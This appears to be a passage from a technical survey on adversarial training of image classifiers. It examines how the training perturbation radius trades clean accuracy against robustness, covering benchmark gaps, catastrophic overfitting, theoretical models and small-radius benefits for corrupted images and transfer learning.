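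A loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. Salman and colleagues used ImageNet networks as fixed feature extractors, training only a simple classifier on top for each of 12 other datasets. On CIFAR-10, features from robust networks gave 95.50% accuracy, and features from ordinary networks gave 81.29%. They chose the best radius separately for each dataset: an L2 radius of 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and values roughly ten times smaller for most of the rest. The curves above don't measure how the radius affects accuracy after a network is adapted to a new task.

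### The gap to matched ordinary models

The sweeps above use a few networks each. Bunzel covers 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, though at only one radius per norm and dataset. The average gaps to the matched ordinary networks, in percentage points, are:

| Dataset and radius | All matches | Same architecture only | Models with the same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 of 96 |
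| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 of 20 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 of 38 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 of 30 |

The middle column matters because 94 of the 184 matches are proxies. Where nobody had published an ordinary-training result for an architecture, Bunzel used the result for a related one. For example, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, whose ordinary accuracy is 95.34%. The larger network would probably score higher with ordinary training, so the true gap is probably wider. On CIFAR-10 the proxies change the average by only about half a point, but they can reverse the result for a single model. The most robust L2 model appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, though that counterpart is a proxy. Among the L2 models with a true match, the best still trails by 0.84 points.

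The average gap at 8/255 is 7.6 points, much smaller than the 13.6 points that PreActResNet-18 loses under PGD training. The leaderboard is skewed toward large networks and elaborate training methods, and about a quarter of its CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra training data. The ordinary baselines come from published code and papers on standard training, so extra data may explain part of the smaller gap. Individual gaps at 8/255 range from 0.1 to 15.8 points, so the radius alone predicts a particular model's accuracy loss rather poorly.

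The averages of 7.6 and 3.5 points come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the radius. In a controlled comparison, MadryLab's ResNet-50 loses 8.2 points at L-infinity 8/255 and 4.4 at L2 0.5. That difference of 3.8 points is close to the 4.1 between the averages. The newest robust models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024, so the averages describe the current leaderboard and may overstate the gap for later models.

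### When a large radius seems cheap

All of these figures measure how much clean accuracy models lose. If training at a large radius fails to make a model robust, the model may keep more clean accuracy, and the failure will look like a success on a curve that shows only clean accuracy.

Addepalli and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and 16/255 with four methods and tested all of them under the same attacks. The methods were PGD training, TRADES, AWP (TRADES with an extra step that perturbs the network's weights), and friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack once it has fooled the network. GAMA in the table is a strong gradient-based attack. The last four columns are percentages.

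| Method | Training radius | Clean | AutoAttack at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 | Square Attack at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 | 28.51 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 | 24.16 |
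| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36 | 48.14 | 15.18 | 25.07 |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27 | 47.34 | 22.93 | 29.47 |

Raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by only 5 points with TRADES, compared with 16 with PGD training. But TRADES trained at 16/255 is worse than TRADES trained at 8/255 in every column. Even against attacks of 16/255, the radius it was trained for, it classifies only 10.10% of images correctly, about half as many as the 8/255 model. AWP has the same problem, though less severely.

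PGD training takes the full loss in clean accuracy, but its accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 rises from 15.77% to 26.73%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 falls by 2.4 points.

At 16/255, friendly adversarial training and TRADES have almost the same clean accuracy (75.27% and 75.30%), so clean accuracy can't distinguish the two models. Friendly adversarial training has more than twice the accuracy of TRADES under the GAMA attack.

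### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting is a more extreme failure that occurs mainly in single-step training. The model's accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rises. Clean accuracy may barely change.

The *SORA* sweep contains an example. MultiGrad is a single-step method that makes three copies of each image, adds different random noise to each, and changes only those pixel values for which all three gradients point the same way. It behaves well up to 12/255 and collapses at 16/255:

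| Training radius | MultiGrad clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 87.56 | 66.49 |
| 8/255 | 80.64 | 48.22 |
| 12/255 | 73.50 | 36.65 |
| 16/255 | 74.87 | 0.00 |

(The 8/255 row comes from the paper's main CIFAR-10 results because the sweep appears to list the AutoAttack figure there by mistake.) At 16/255, MultiGrad has 13.7 points more clean accuracy than N-FGSM but no robustness. Its clean accuracy also rises between 12/255 and 16/255, and any such rise with the radius is a good reason to suspect a collapse. The runs also vary more at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, compared with less than 0.4 at the other radii.

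This happens because a single-step attack computes the gradient at one point and takes one long step, and the network trains on the resulting image. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line along the step, so the step ends close to the worst point. But training lowers the loss only at that endpoint, and the network can achieve this by bending the loss surface so that the loss rises partway along the step and falls again before the end. The step then passes over the peak and ends where the loss is low, sometimes lower than on the original image. Training on such examples bends the surface further. A multi-step attack takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient at each one, so it finds the peak.

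*SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to resist changes of one particular size. For example, a PreActResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 correctly classifies 38.17% of images under single-step attacks at a test radius of 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255, and 58.07% at 9/255. Accuracy against the worst permitted change can never increase with the radius, so the single-step attack at 5/255 must be missing changes that the attack at 3/255 finds. Under PGD, the same model scores below 0.2% at all of these radii. If it were tested only with single-step attacks, its clean accuracy of 83.80% would look like a 4.4-point improvement over PGD training.

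A larger radius raises the risk because the single step is longer and the loss can curve more along it. Randomness lowers the risk by making the end of the step harder to predict, which is probably why N-FGSM still works at 16/255. That protection depends on the dataset. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM has 74.86% clean accuracy, but only 18.84% under ten-step PGD and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Ten-step PGD training on the same data reaches 50.70% under AutoAttack.

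Some collapses are partial. ATAS, a single-step method that takes shorter steps on images with large gradients, has 83.89% clean accuracy at 16/255 in the CIFAR-10 sweep, only 9 points below ordinary training. Its accuracy under PGD is 8.86%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs, so some runs seem to have kept a little robustness and others almost none. A collapse also doesn't always preserve clean accuracy. Plain FGSM on PathMNIST ends with 36.54% clean accuracy, less than half that of ordinary training.

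The usual way to catch a collapse is to run a short multi-step attack on held-out images during training and watch for a gap between single-step and multi-step accuracy. *SORA* instead proposes tracking the cosine similarity between the loss gradients before and after the step, which adds almost no computation because training already computes both. The similarity stays near one while the loss is close to linear and drops towards zero when the loss curves. In one FGSM run, it started falling about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly separated.

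### Comparing a remedy with a smaller radius

Many papers propose changes to adversarial training that recover clean accuracy, but lowering the training radius, or β in TRADES, does so without a new method. A proposed change is therefore useful only if it beats ordinary adversarial training at a smaller radius, or TRADES with a smaller β, when all the models are tested with the same attack at the same radius.

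The comparison works as follows.

1. Fix the attack and the test radius t before looking at any results.
2. Train the standard method at several radii up to and including the one the remedy uses. If the method is TRADES, vary β as well.
3. For every model, record clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R at radius t.
4. Check whether any standard model, or any mixture of two, matches the remedy on both C and R.

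Models trained with the standard method are available at only a few radii, but mixing two of them gives the trade-offs in between. Suppose model A answers a randomly chosen fraction p of the inputs and model B answers the rest. If C and R are a model's clean and robust accuracy, the mixture's expected clean accuracy is pC_A + (1 − p)C_B, and its expected robust accuracy is at least pR_A + (1 − p)R_B, even if the attacker knows which model will answer. Mixing can therefore achieve every point on the straight line between the two models, so a remedy has to lie above that line to be an improvement.

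Results from Addepalli and colleagues let us compare friendly adversarial training at 16/255 with a mixture of two PGD-trained models. Using the 8/255 PGD model for 64% of inputs and the 16/255 PGD model for the rest gives the same clean accuracy as friendly training, 75.27%. Under GAMA at 16/255, friendly training scores 22.93%, 3.2 points more than the roughly 19.7% the mixture would score. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, friendly training scores 47.34%, and the mixture would score about 47.7%. Friendly training therefore improves robustness only against the larger attacks, at least relative to these two PGD models. A PGD model trained at around 11/255 might do better than the mixture, which would shrink this advantage.

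TRADES at 16/255 doesn't need a mixture, because TRADES at 8/255 beats it on both measures.

The sweep in *SORA* doesn't report how N-FGSM trained at 12/255 performs against attacks of 16/255, which a reader would need to judge the paper's own method at 16/255. Trained at 16/255, SORA has 67.66% clean accuracy and 27.12% under PGD, while N-FGSM has 61.20% and 29.23%. SORA therefore gives up 2.1 points of robustness for 6.5 points of clean accuracy. N-FGSM trained at 12/255 has even higher clean accuracy, 69.36%, but the sweep gives its robust accuracy only at 12/255. At 8/255 the two methods are almost level, with 79.90% clean accuracy and 43.83% under AutoAttack for SORA, and 79.05% and 43.95% for N-FGSM.

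A method can also weaken its training attack without changing its stated radius. When N-FGSM halves its step at a stated radius of 8/255, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 79.05% to 86.57%, and accuracy under PGD falls from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA has a similar setting, the largest step it may take for each pixel value:

| Largest step (stated radius 8/255) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ten-step PGD (%) |
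| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5ε | 83.97 | 45.70 |
| 2ε | 79.84 | 48.70 |
| 2.5ε | 75.87 | 49.36 |

Clean accuracy varies by 8 points here, about as much as it does between radii of 4/255 and 8/255 in the N-FGSM sweep. Even the number of attack steps affects clean accuracy at a fixed radius. At 8/255, two-step PGD training gives 83.78% clean accuracy and 42.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step training gives 79.37% and 46.15%. So if a remedy changes the training attack in any way, we learn little from a comparison at equal stated radius, and only a comparison under the same test attack is fair.

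The same caution applies to β. Zhang and colleagues changed clean accuracy by almost ten points by varying β alone. If a modified TRADES gains three points of clean accuracy over standard TRADES at β = 6 and loses a little robustness, the obvious comparison is standard TRADES with a β of 3 or 4.

The baseline also has to be well trained, because a method that beats a PGD model trained for too long may only be recovering robustness that early stopping would have given. The code repository *robust overfitting* reports that stopping PGD training early improves robust test error by 8%, which puts plain PGD level with TRADES or slightly ahead of it. The published TRADES results also relied on early stopping, and TRADES gets markedly worse without it. *SORA* also reports similar results for the two methods on PreActResNet-18 at 8/255. PGD training has 79.37% clean accuracy and 46.15% accuracy under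 AutoAttack, while TRADES with β = 6 has 78.45% and 46.50%.

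## Why a larger radius costs more clean accuracy

A larger training radius can lower clean accuracy even when no permitted change alters what an image shows. Many patterns in images predict the class only weakly. An ordinary classifier gains accuracy by adding up thousands of them, but an attacker can shift each one by ε. If ε exceeds a pattern's own signal, relying on it lowers accuracy under attack. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore such patterns, so the classifier loses the accuracy they provided on unaltered images.

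### Strong and weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple classification problem that isolates this effect. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features (numbers the classifier can use):

- one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- d weak features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

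If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.6% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, a quarter of the signal, so the average has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so an ordinary classifier does best by relying on the weak ones.

An L-infinity attacker can move every weak feature, and therefore their average, by ε in the wrong direction. At ε = η = 0.04, this removes the signal. At ε = 2η = 0.08, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so their average almost always indicates the wrong class. The strong feature keeps its sign unless ε reaches 1.

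Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the trade-off when ε ≥ 2η. A classifier with clean error a has robust accuracy of at most ap/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof compares two groups of inputs: typical ones, whose strong feature points to the correct class, and unusual ones, whose strong feature points to the wrong class. The attack makes a typical input's weak features point to the other class, so the input looks exactly like an unaltered unusual input from that class. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so it gets attacked typical inputs right only as often as it gets clean unusual inputs wrong. Unusual inputs make up 5% of the data, so with a clean error of 1%, the classifier gets at most 20% of them wrong. It therefore gets at most 20% of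 attacked typical inputs right. Typical inputs make up the other 95% of the data, so accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier gives the weak features no weight, so clean and robust accuracy are both 95% at any radius from 2η up to 1. More data would not recover the lost clean accuracy, because the trade-off is a property of the data distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training at an L-infinity radius of 0.2 gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They also trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels, and it was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy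 but lowered its robustness.

### The Gaussian case

Real features differ in strength. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the best linear classifier for any set of strengths when the noise is Gaussian. Each input is x = yμ + z, where the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, μ lists the mean of each feature, and z is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the features. We can assume that no mean is negative, because flipping a feature's sign changes nothing important.

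1. **No attack.** The quantity y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. It has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the L2 length of the weights. The clean error is therefore Φ(−w·μ/‖w‖₂), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.
2. **Worst attack.** An L-infinity attacker moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.
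3. **Best weights.** The robust error is smallest when the following ratio is largest:

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\varepsilon)}{\|w\|_2}\qquad (w_i\ge 0)$$

A feature with a mean below ε can only lower the sum, so its best weight is zero. For the others, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio is largest when the weights are proportional to μᵢ − ε. The solution is

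$$w_i=\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)$$

Training at radius ε thus shrinks every weight by ε and removes those that would fall below zero.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and 100 features have mean 0.1. The last column of the table gives the robust error of the ordinary classifier, whose weights stay at μ.

| Radius ε | Strong weight | Each weak weight | Clean error (%) | Robust error at ε (%) | Ordinary classifier's robust error at ε (%) |
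| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 21.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 15.9 | 18.4 | 26.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 15.9 | 21.2 | 55.6 |

The clean error starts flat because the weights at radius ε = 0 minimise it, and small changes in the weights near a minimum have almost no effect. It initially rises with the square of ε. The curve then steepens because the same ε removes a much larger share of a small weight than of a large one. At ε = 0.08, the weak features have lost 80% of their weight and the strong one 8%. At ε = 0.1, the weak features' weights reach zero, and the clean error stays at 15.9% until ε reaches 1, when the strong feature's weight also reaches zero.

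Shrinking the weights lowers clean accuracy only because the features differ in strength. If all the means were equal, every weight would shrink by the same proportion and the predictions would not change.

Real networks share some of this shape. Tsipras and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, where clean accuracy was 99.31% with ordinary training, 99.36% at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, 98.99% at 0.2 and 97.37% at 0.3, so it was nearly flat at first and then fell faster. On CIFAR-10, their network's accuracy fell from 92.20% with ordinary training to 89.64% at 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. This curve also steepens, from a loss of 1.3 points per 1/255 to 1.7, but any flat part must lie below 2/255. None of the CIFAR-10 curves measured up to 16/255 has a plateau, except where training failed. This is probably because images contain features of every strength, so each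 increase in the radius removes a few more.

### Other norms, rare classes and narrow classes

With balanced Gaussian classes, adversarial training with an L2 radius does not reduce clean accuracy. An L2 attacker lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₂, so a linear classifier's robust accuracy depends on w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε, and the same weights maximise this for every ε. Dobriban and colleagues proved that no other classifier, linear or not, does better against this attacker as long as ε is less than ‖μ‖₂. But networks do lose clean accuracy under L2 training, so real data must have some structure that the Gaussian model lacks.

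Unequal class sizes may be one reason a larger radius reduces clean accuracy more. The attack brings the two classes closer together, which makes the features less informative, so the best robust classifier relies more on which class is common and moves its boundary towards the rare class. If ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and one class makes up 20% of the data, training at an L2 radius of 0.5 raises overall clean error only from 11.2% to 13.7%, but raises the error on the rare class from 38% to 65%.

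Dobriban and colleagues also studied three classes arranged in a line. A classifier is robustly correct on a middle-class input only if both boundaries are more than ε away, so a middle region narrower than 2ε gives no robust accuracy on that class. The best robust linear classifier therefore either makes the region wider than 2ε or drops the class, misclassifying every unaltered input from it. The switch from keeping the class to dropping it is abrupt, so a slightly larger radius can cause a jump in clean error.

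### How far the decision boundary moves

The Gaussian results for L-infinity cover only linear classifiers. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow the classifier to have any shape. They compare it with the Bayes classifier, which assigns each point to the class that is more likely there and so has the lowest possible clean error. Their main assumptions are:

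- There are two classes with continuous probability densities, and at every point at least one density is positive.
- Near the Bayes boundary, the densities change at a bounded rate, and the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.
- Training finds a classifier with the lowest possible robust error.

Within any bounded region, for ε up to 1, they prove that the robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier by a distance of at most

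$$C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ if the Bayes boundary has corners,}\qquad C_1\,\varepsilon\ \text{ if it is smooth.}$$

The distance between the two classifiers is the greatest distance from any point in one classifier's region for a class to the other's region for that class. The result holds for every norm, though for L-infinity the definition of "smooth" also includes some shapes with corners, such as a cube.

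Adversarial training moves the decision boundary because a shorter boundary has fewer inputs within ε of it. In the TRADES analysis, the boundary error is roughly ε times the boundary's length, weighted by how much data lies nearby. Suppose one class occupies a disc of radius 1. Shrinking the disc by h shortens its edge by 2πh, which reduces the boundary error by about 2πεh. It also misclassifies a thin ring, which adds about πh² to the clean error if the difference between the class densities equals the distance from the edge. The total error is lowest at h = ε. Rounding off a sharp corner at scale r reduces the boundary error in proportion to εr and increases the clean error in proportion to r³, so the best r is proportional to √ε.

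The bound also limits the loss of clean accuracy. If the boundary moves by h, it misassigns a strip of width h, where the density difference is at most proportional to h. The extra clean error within the region is therefore at most proportional to h², which is proportional to ε² for a smooth boundary and to ε for one with corners. For a smooth boundary, the loss therefore has zero slope at ε = 0, as in the Gaussian example.

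However, the bound is of little use for actual image classifiers. For a smooth boundary, the constant C₁ is proportional to d, the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dε is about 96, while no two images are more than 1 apart in the L-infinity norm. Unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01, the bound allows the boundary to be anywhere. It is still much better than an earlier bound by two of the same authors, which was proportional to ε^(1/(d + 2)) and so barely shrank with ε in high dimensions.

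Morris and colleagues present their result as support for Nakkiran's proposal that robust training loses accuracy because the models are too simple. They describe the trade-off found by Tsipras and colleagues as one for linear classifiers, but that paper's theorem for ε ≥ 2η covers every classifier. The two results don't contradict each other, because the newer theorem requires a continuous density and the strong feature in the older one takes only two values. Even where the newer theorem applies, a large constant allows a large loss at a small radius.

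### Finite data and limited networks

These calculations all assume that the trainer knows the distribution exactly. Morris and colleagues extend their bound to finite training sets, but the examples have to cover the space densely. If the boundary has corners, this takes roughly ε to the power −3d/2 examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images, that number has nearly 7,000 digits at ε = 8/255.

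With little data, a larger radius can improve clean accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues show that training on a finite sample with a simple linear loss shrinks the *estimated* means by ε in the same way. In the worked example, 25 training examples give each estimated mean an error of about 0.2, twice the signal of a weak feature. Clean error falls from about 21% at ε = 0 to about 19% at ε = 0.2, because the shrinkage removes more noise than signal. With exact means, the same radius doubles the clean error. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training also improved the clean accuracy of networks trained on small subsets of MNIST, but the benefit faded as the training set grew and eventually became a loss.

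A network that is too small can lose even more clean accuracy, since it may be able to represent an accurate boundary or a robust one but not a boundary that is both. WideResNet-28-10 loses less accuracy than PreActResNet-18, which is consistent with this explanation, though the two networks differ in more than size.

### Conflicting gradients

Training may also fail to find the best weights that the network could have. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, blame part of the accuracy loss on this. They study training that minimises a weighted average of the clean loss and the loss on attacked images. Each loss has its own gradient with respect to the weights, g_c for the clean loss and g_a for the adversarial one. When the gradients point in different directions, a step that lowers one loss may raise the other. Xue and colleagues measure the conflict as

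$$\|g_c\|_2\,\|g_a\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

which is zero when the gradients point the same way and largest, for given lengths, when they are opposite. They prove upper bounds that grow with ε² for L2 attacks and d²ε² for L-infinity attacks. The square has a simple explanation. The conflict is never more than half the squared distance between the two gradients, and if the gradient changes at a bounded rate as the image changes, that distance is at most proportional to the size of the perturbation.

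*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, includes an experiment showing that the conflict actually grows with the radius, which an upper bound alone doesn't show. The experiment uses a linear classifier for handwritten ones and twos. The worst attack on this model has an exact formula, so weak attacks can't distort the result. As the L-infinity radius rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the conflict grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. The preprint's measurements on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 compare networks and attacks rather than radii.

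The experiment doesn't show that the conflict causes the loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients trap the weights in poor local optima, but the loss of this linear classifier is convex, so it has no poor local optima. The accuracy must have fallen because the objective changed with the radius. Conflict is also normal at the end of successful training. At a minimum of the equally weighted average of two losses, their gradients sum to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

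Their remedy changes the update at each training step. It computes the cosine φ between the two gradients and compares it with a chosen threshold γ:

- If φ is above γ, the step uses the clean gradient alone.
- Otherwise, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one that the cosine between the sum and the clean gradient is exactly γ.

With γ = 0.8 and clean and adversarial gradients of equal length at right angles, the step adds 1.33 times the clean gradient. If the cosine φ between them is −0.5, it adds 1.65 times the clean gradient. The step therefore gives more weight to clean accuracy when the gradients conflict more. Setting γ = 1 amounts to ordinary training.

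For ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the method with γ = 0.8 reached 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% for an equally weighted average of the two losses. The table shows both models' accuracy (%) under PGD and AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and is used in AutoAttack.

| Test radius | PGD, equal weights | PGD, conflict-aware | AutoPGD, equal weights | AutoPGD, conflict-aware |
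| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 47.03 | 74.42 | 39.96 | 63.01 |
| 16/255 | 42.48 | 73.11 | 24.86 | 55.55 |
| 24/255 | 40.50 | 71.89 | 19.63 | 48.86 |
| 32/255 | 38.77 | 70.33 | 15.89 | 44.55 |

The PGD figures are hard to believe. Quadrupling the test radius to 32/255 lowers the conflict-aware model's accuracy by only 4 points, although every pixel value can then change by an eighth of its range. Another multi-step attack in the same comparison gives identical results at 24/255 and 32/255, which would happen if its steps were too short to use the larger radius. The 18-point drop under AutoPGD is more credible, but AutoPGD is only part of AutoAttack, and these CIFAR-10 results don't include the full test. Xue and colleagues used AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, where they report a smaller advantage.

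Across a range of loss weights and γ values on CIFAR-10, most conflict-aware models had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than the weighted-average models. This comparison is fairer than one at a single setting, but it depends on the same kinds of attack.

Another experiment increased the training radius, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy with equal weights but raised both with the conflict-aware update. The larger radius is 16/255 in the text but 12/255 in the figure caption. The rise in clean accuracy would be remarkable if the robustness is real, but MultiGrad's clean accuracy also rose when its robustness collapsed at 16/255. Only a full AutoAttack test of the models trained at the larger radius could rule out a similar failure.

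## Very small radii: little cost, and sometimes a gain

Adversarial training at a very small radius, such as L-infinity 1/255 or L2 0.1 on CIFAR-10, lowers clean accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting model is much more robust to noise, blur and compression, and its features sometimes transfer better to other tasks. A very small radius is worth considering for those benefits, but it is a poor defence against attacks at the usual radii. Clean accuracy can also rise, mostly in language models and in large image networks trained with a modified method.

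### Clean accuracy and corrupted images

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks at many radii and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of artificial damage at five levels of severity. The best L-infinity radius for damaged images was 1/255, which raised accuracy on them from 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.3%. At 8/255, accuracy on damaged images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

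The best L2 radius was 0.1, which gave 93.6% clean accuracy. The table gives accuracy (%) on damaged images for a range of L2 training radii.

| L2 training radius | Average of 15 kinds | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | Fog | Low contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.6 | 47.1 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 |
| 0.01 | 78.2 | 59.6 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 72.3 |
| 0.05 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 |
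| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 90.2 | 77.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.2 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 0.5 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.0 | 73.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 54.1 | 44.0 |

Even the mildest Gaussian noise in this test has an L2 size of about 2.2, more than 20 times the best training radius of 0.1. Training at that radius still helps because random noise mostly points in harmless directions, so it has to be much larger than an attack to reach the decision boundary. Training that moves the boundary further away in the worst direction usually moves it further away in typical directions too.

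Adversarial training lowers accuracy on images with fog or low contrast at every radius, even 0.01. Both corruptions shrink the differences between pixel values, so a model that has learned to ignore faint patterns probably has fewer patterns it can use. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that L-infinity adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially those with fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier studies used existing robust models without adjusting the radius. In their table, adjusting the radius improves average accuracy across corruptions but doesn't eliminate the loss on fog or low contrast.

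The loss of 1.8 points at 1/255 is small in absolute terms, but it raises the number of errors on clean images by about a third. Clean accuracy also falls at least as fast per 1/255 here as it does at larger radii. If clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays flat at first as the radius grows from zero, as it does in the Gaussian model, the flat region must end below 1/255.

On larger images, an L-infinity radius of 1/255 isn't tiny. On ImageNet, it allows an L2 change of up to 1.5, and training with it lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with only 0.2 points at an L2 radius of 0.05. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, Kireev and colleagues chose the radii that worked best on damaged images. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but accuracy on damaged images rose only from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity training and 48.4% with L2 training.

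AugMix is a better first choice than small-radius adversarial training if the only goal is a model that handles corrupted images. It trains on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and it reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 95.0% on clean images, beating small-radius training on both. Combining AugMix with L2 adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images to 88.3%, so the two methods partly complement each other.

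Small-radius training at least takes little compute. The loss is close to linear over such a short distance, so a single-step attack works about as well as a multi-step one. On CIFAR-10, training took 1.3 hours instead of 0.8.

### Features for other tasks

When Salman and colleagues used ImageNet networks as fixed feature extractors, the best L2 training radius depended strongly on the new dataset. Here are the accuracies (%) for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of 100 aircraft models, 500 bird species, objects (Caltech-256), and 37 pet breeds.

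| L2 radius on ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Aircraft | Birds | Caltech-256 | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 79.61 | 37.27 | 48.35 | 82.21 | 90.92 |
| 0.05 | 83.78 | 39.71 | 48.24 | 82.51 | 91.16 |
| 0.1 | 85.35 | 38.79 | 49.19 | 82.10 | 91.05 |
| 0.25 | 89.31 | 41.58 | 48.73 | 81.50 | 90.48 |
| 1 | 92.86 | 41.83 | 45.38 | 79.72 | 87.84 |
| 3 | 94.77 | 39.32 | 37.10 | 75.42 | 82.54 |

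Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises 15 points at a radius of 3, although ImageNet accuracy falls sharply at that radius. Accuracy on Aircraft rises more than 4 points at a radius of 0.25. For birds, Caltech-256 and pets, the best radius adds less than a point, and large radii reduce accuracy substantially.

An even smaller L-infinity radius, 0.5/255, brings most of the CIFAR gain, though it is only half a grey level and too small to store in an 8-bit file. Training ResNet-50 at this radius raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.16% to 90.55%. Raising the radius to 8/255 added only another 3 points.

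Some of the gains that Salman and colleagues report may have little to do with robustness. For WideResNet-50-4, the widest network in the study, CIFAR-10 accuracy jumps from 79.81% at radius 0 to 89.90% at radius 0.01, a perturbation with a root-mean-square size of less than a hundredth of a grey level. At the same radius, the accuracy of the other three networks changes by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. This sudden jump suggests that something else differed between the ordinary wide network and the robust ones. That matters because the wide network also has the best robust results on food and scene recognition. On the food dataset, the best robust network beats the best ordinary one by 3.6 points, but ResNet-50 gains only about half a point.

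Image resolution seems to explain much of the variation in the best radius. Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again before extracting features. With ResNet-50, this raised the best radius from 0.05 to 3 for Caltech-256 and from 0.03 to 1 for pets. At radius 3, accuracy on Caltech-256 was 59.79%, compared with 42.73% for ordinary features.

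They suggest that the best radius depends on how fine the differences between classes are. Enlarging a small image spreads each difference over many pixels. This increases the L2 distance between classes, so training at a larger radius removes less of what separates them. Shrinking an image also destroys the fine detail that ordinary features may rely on, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

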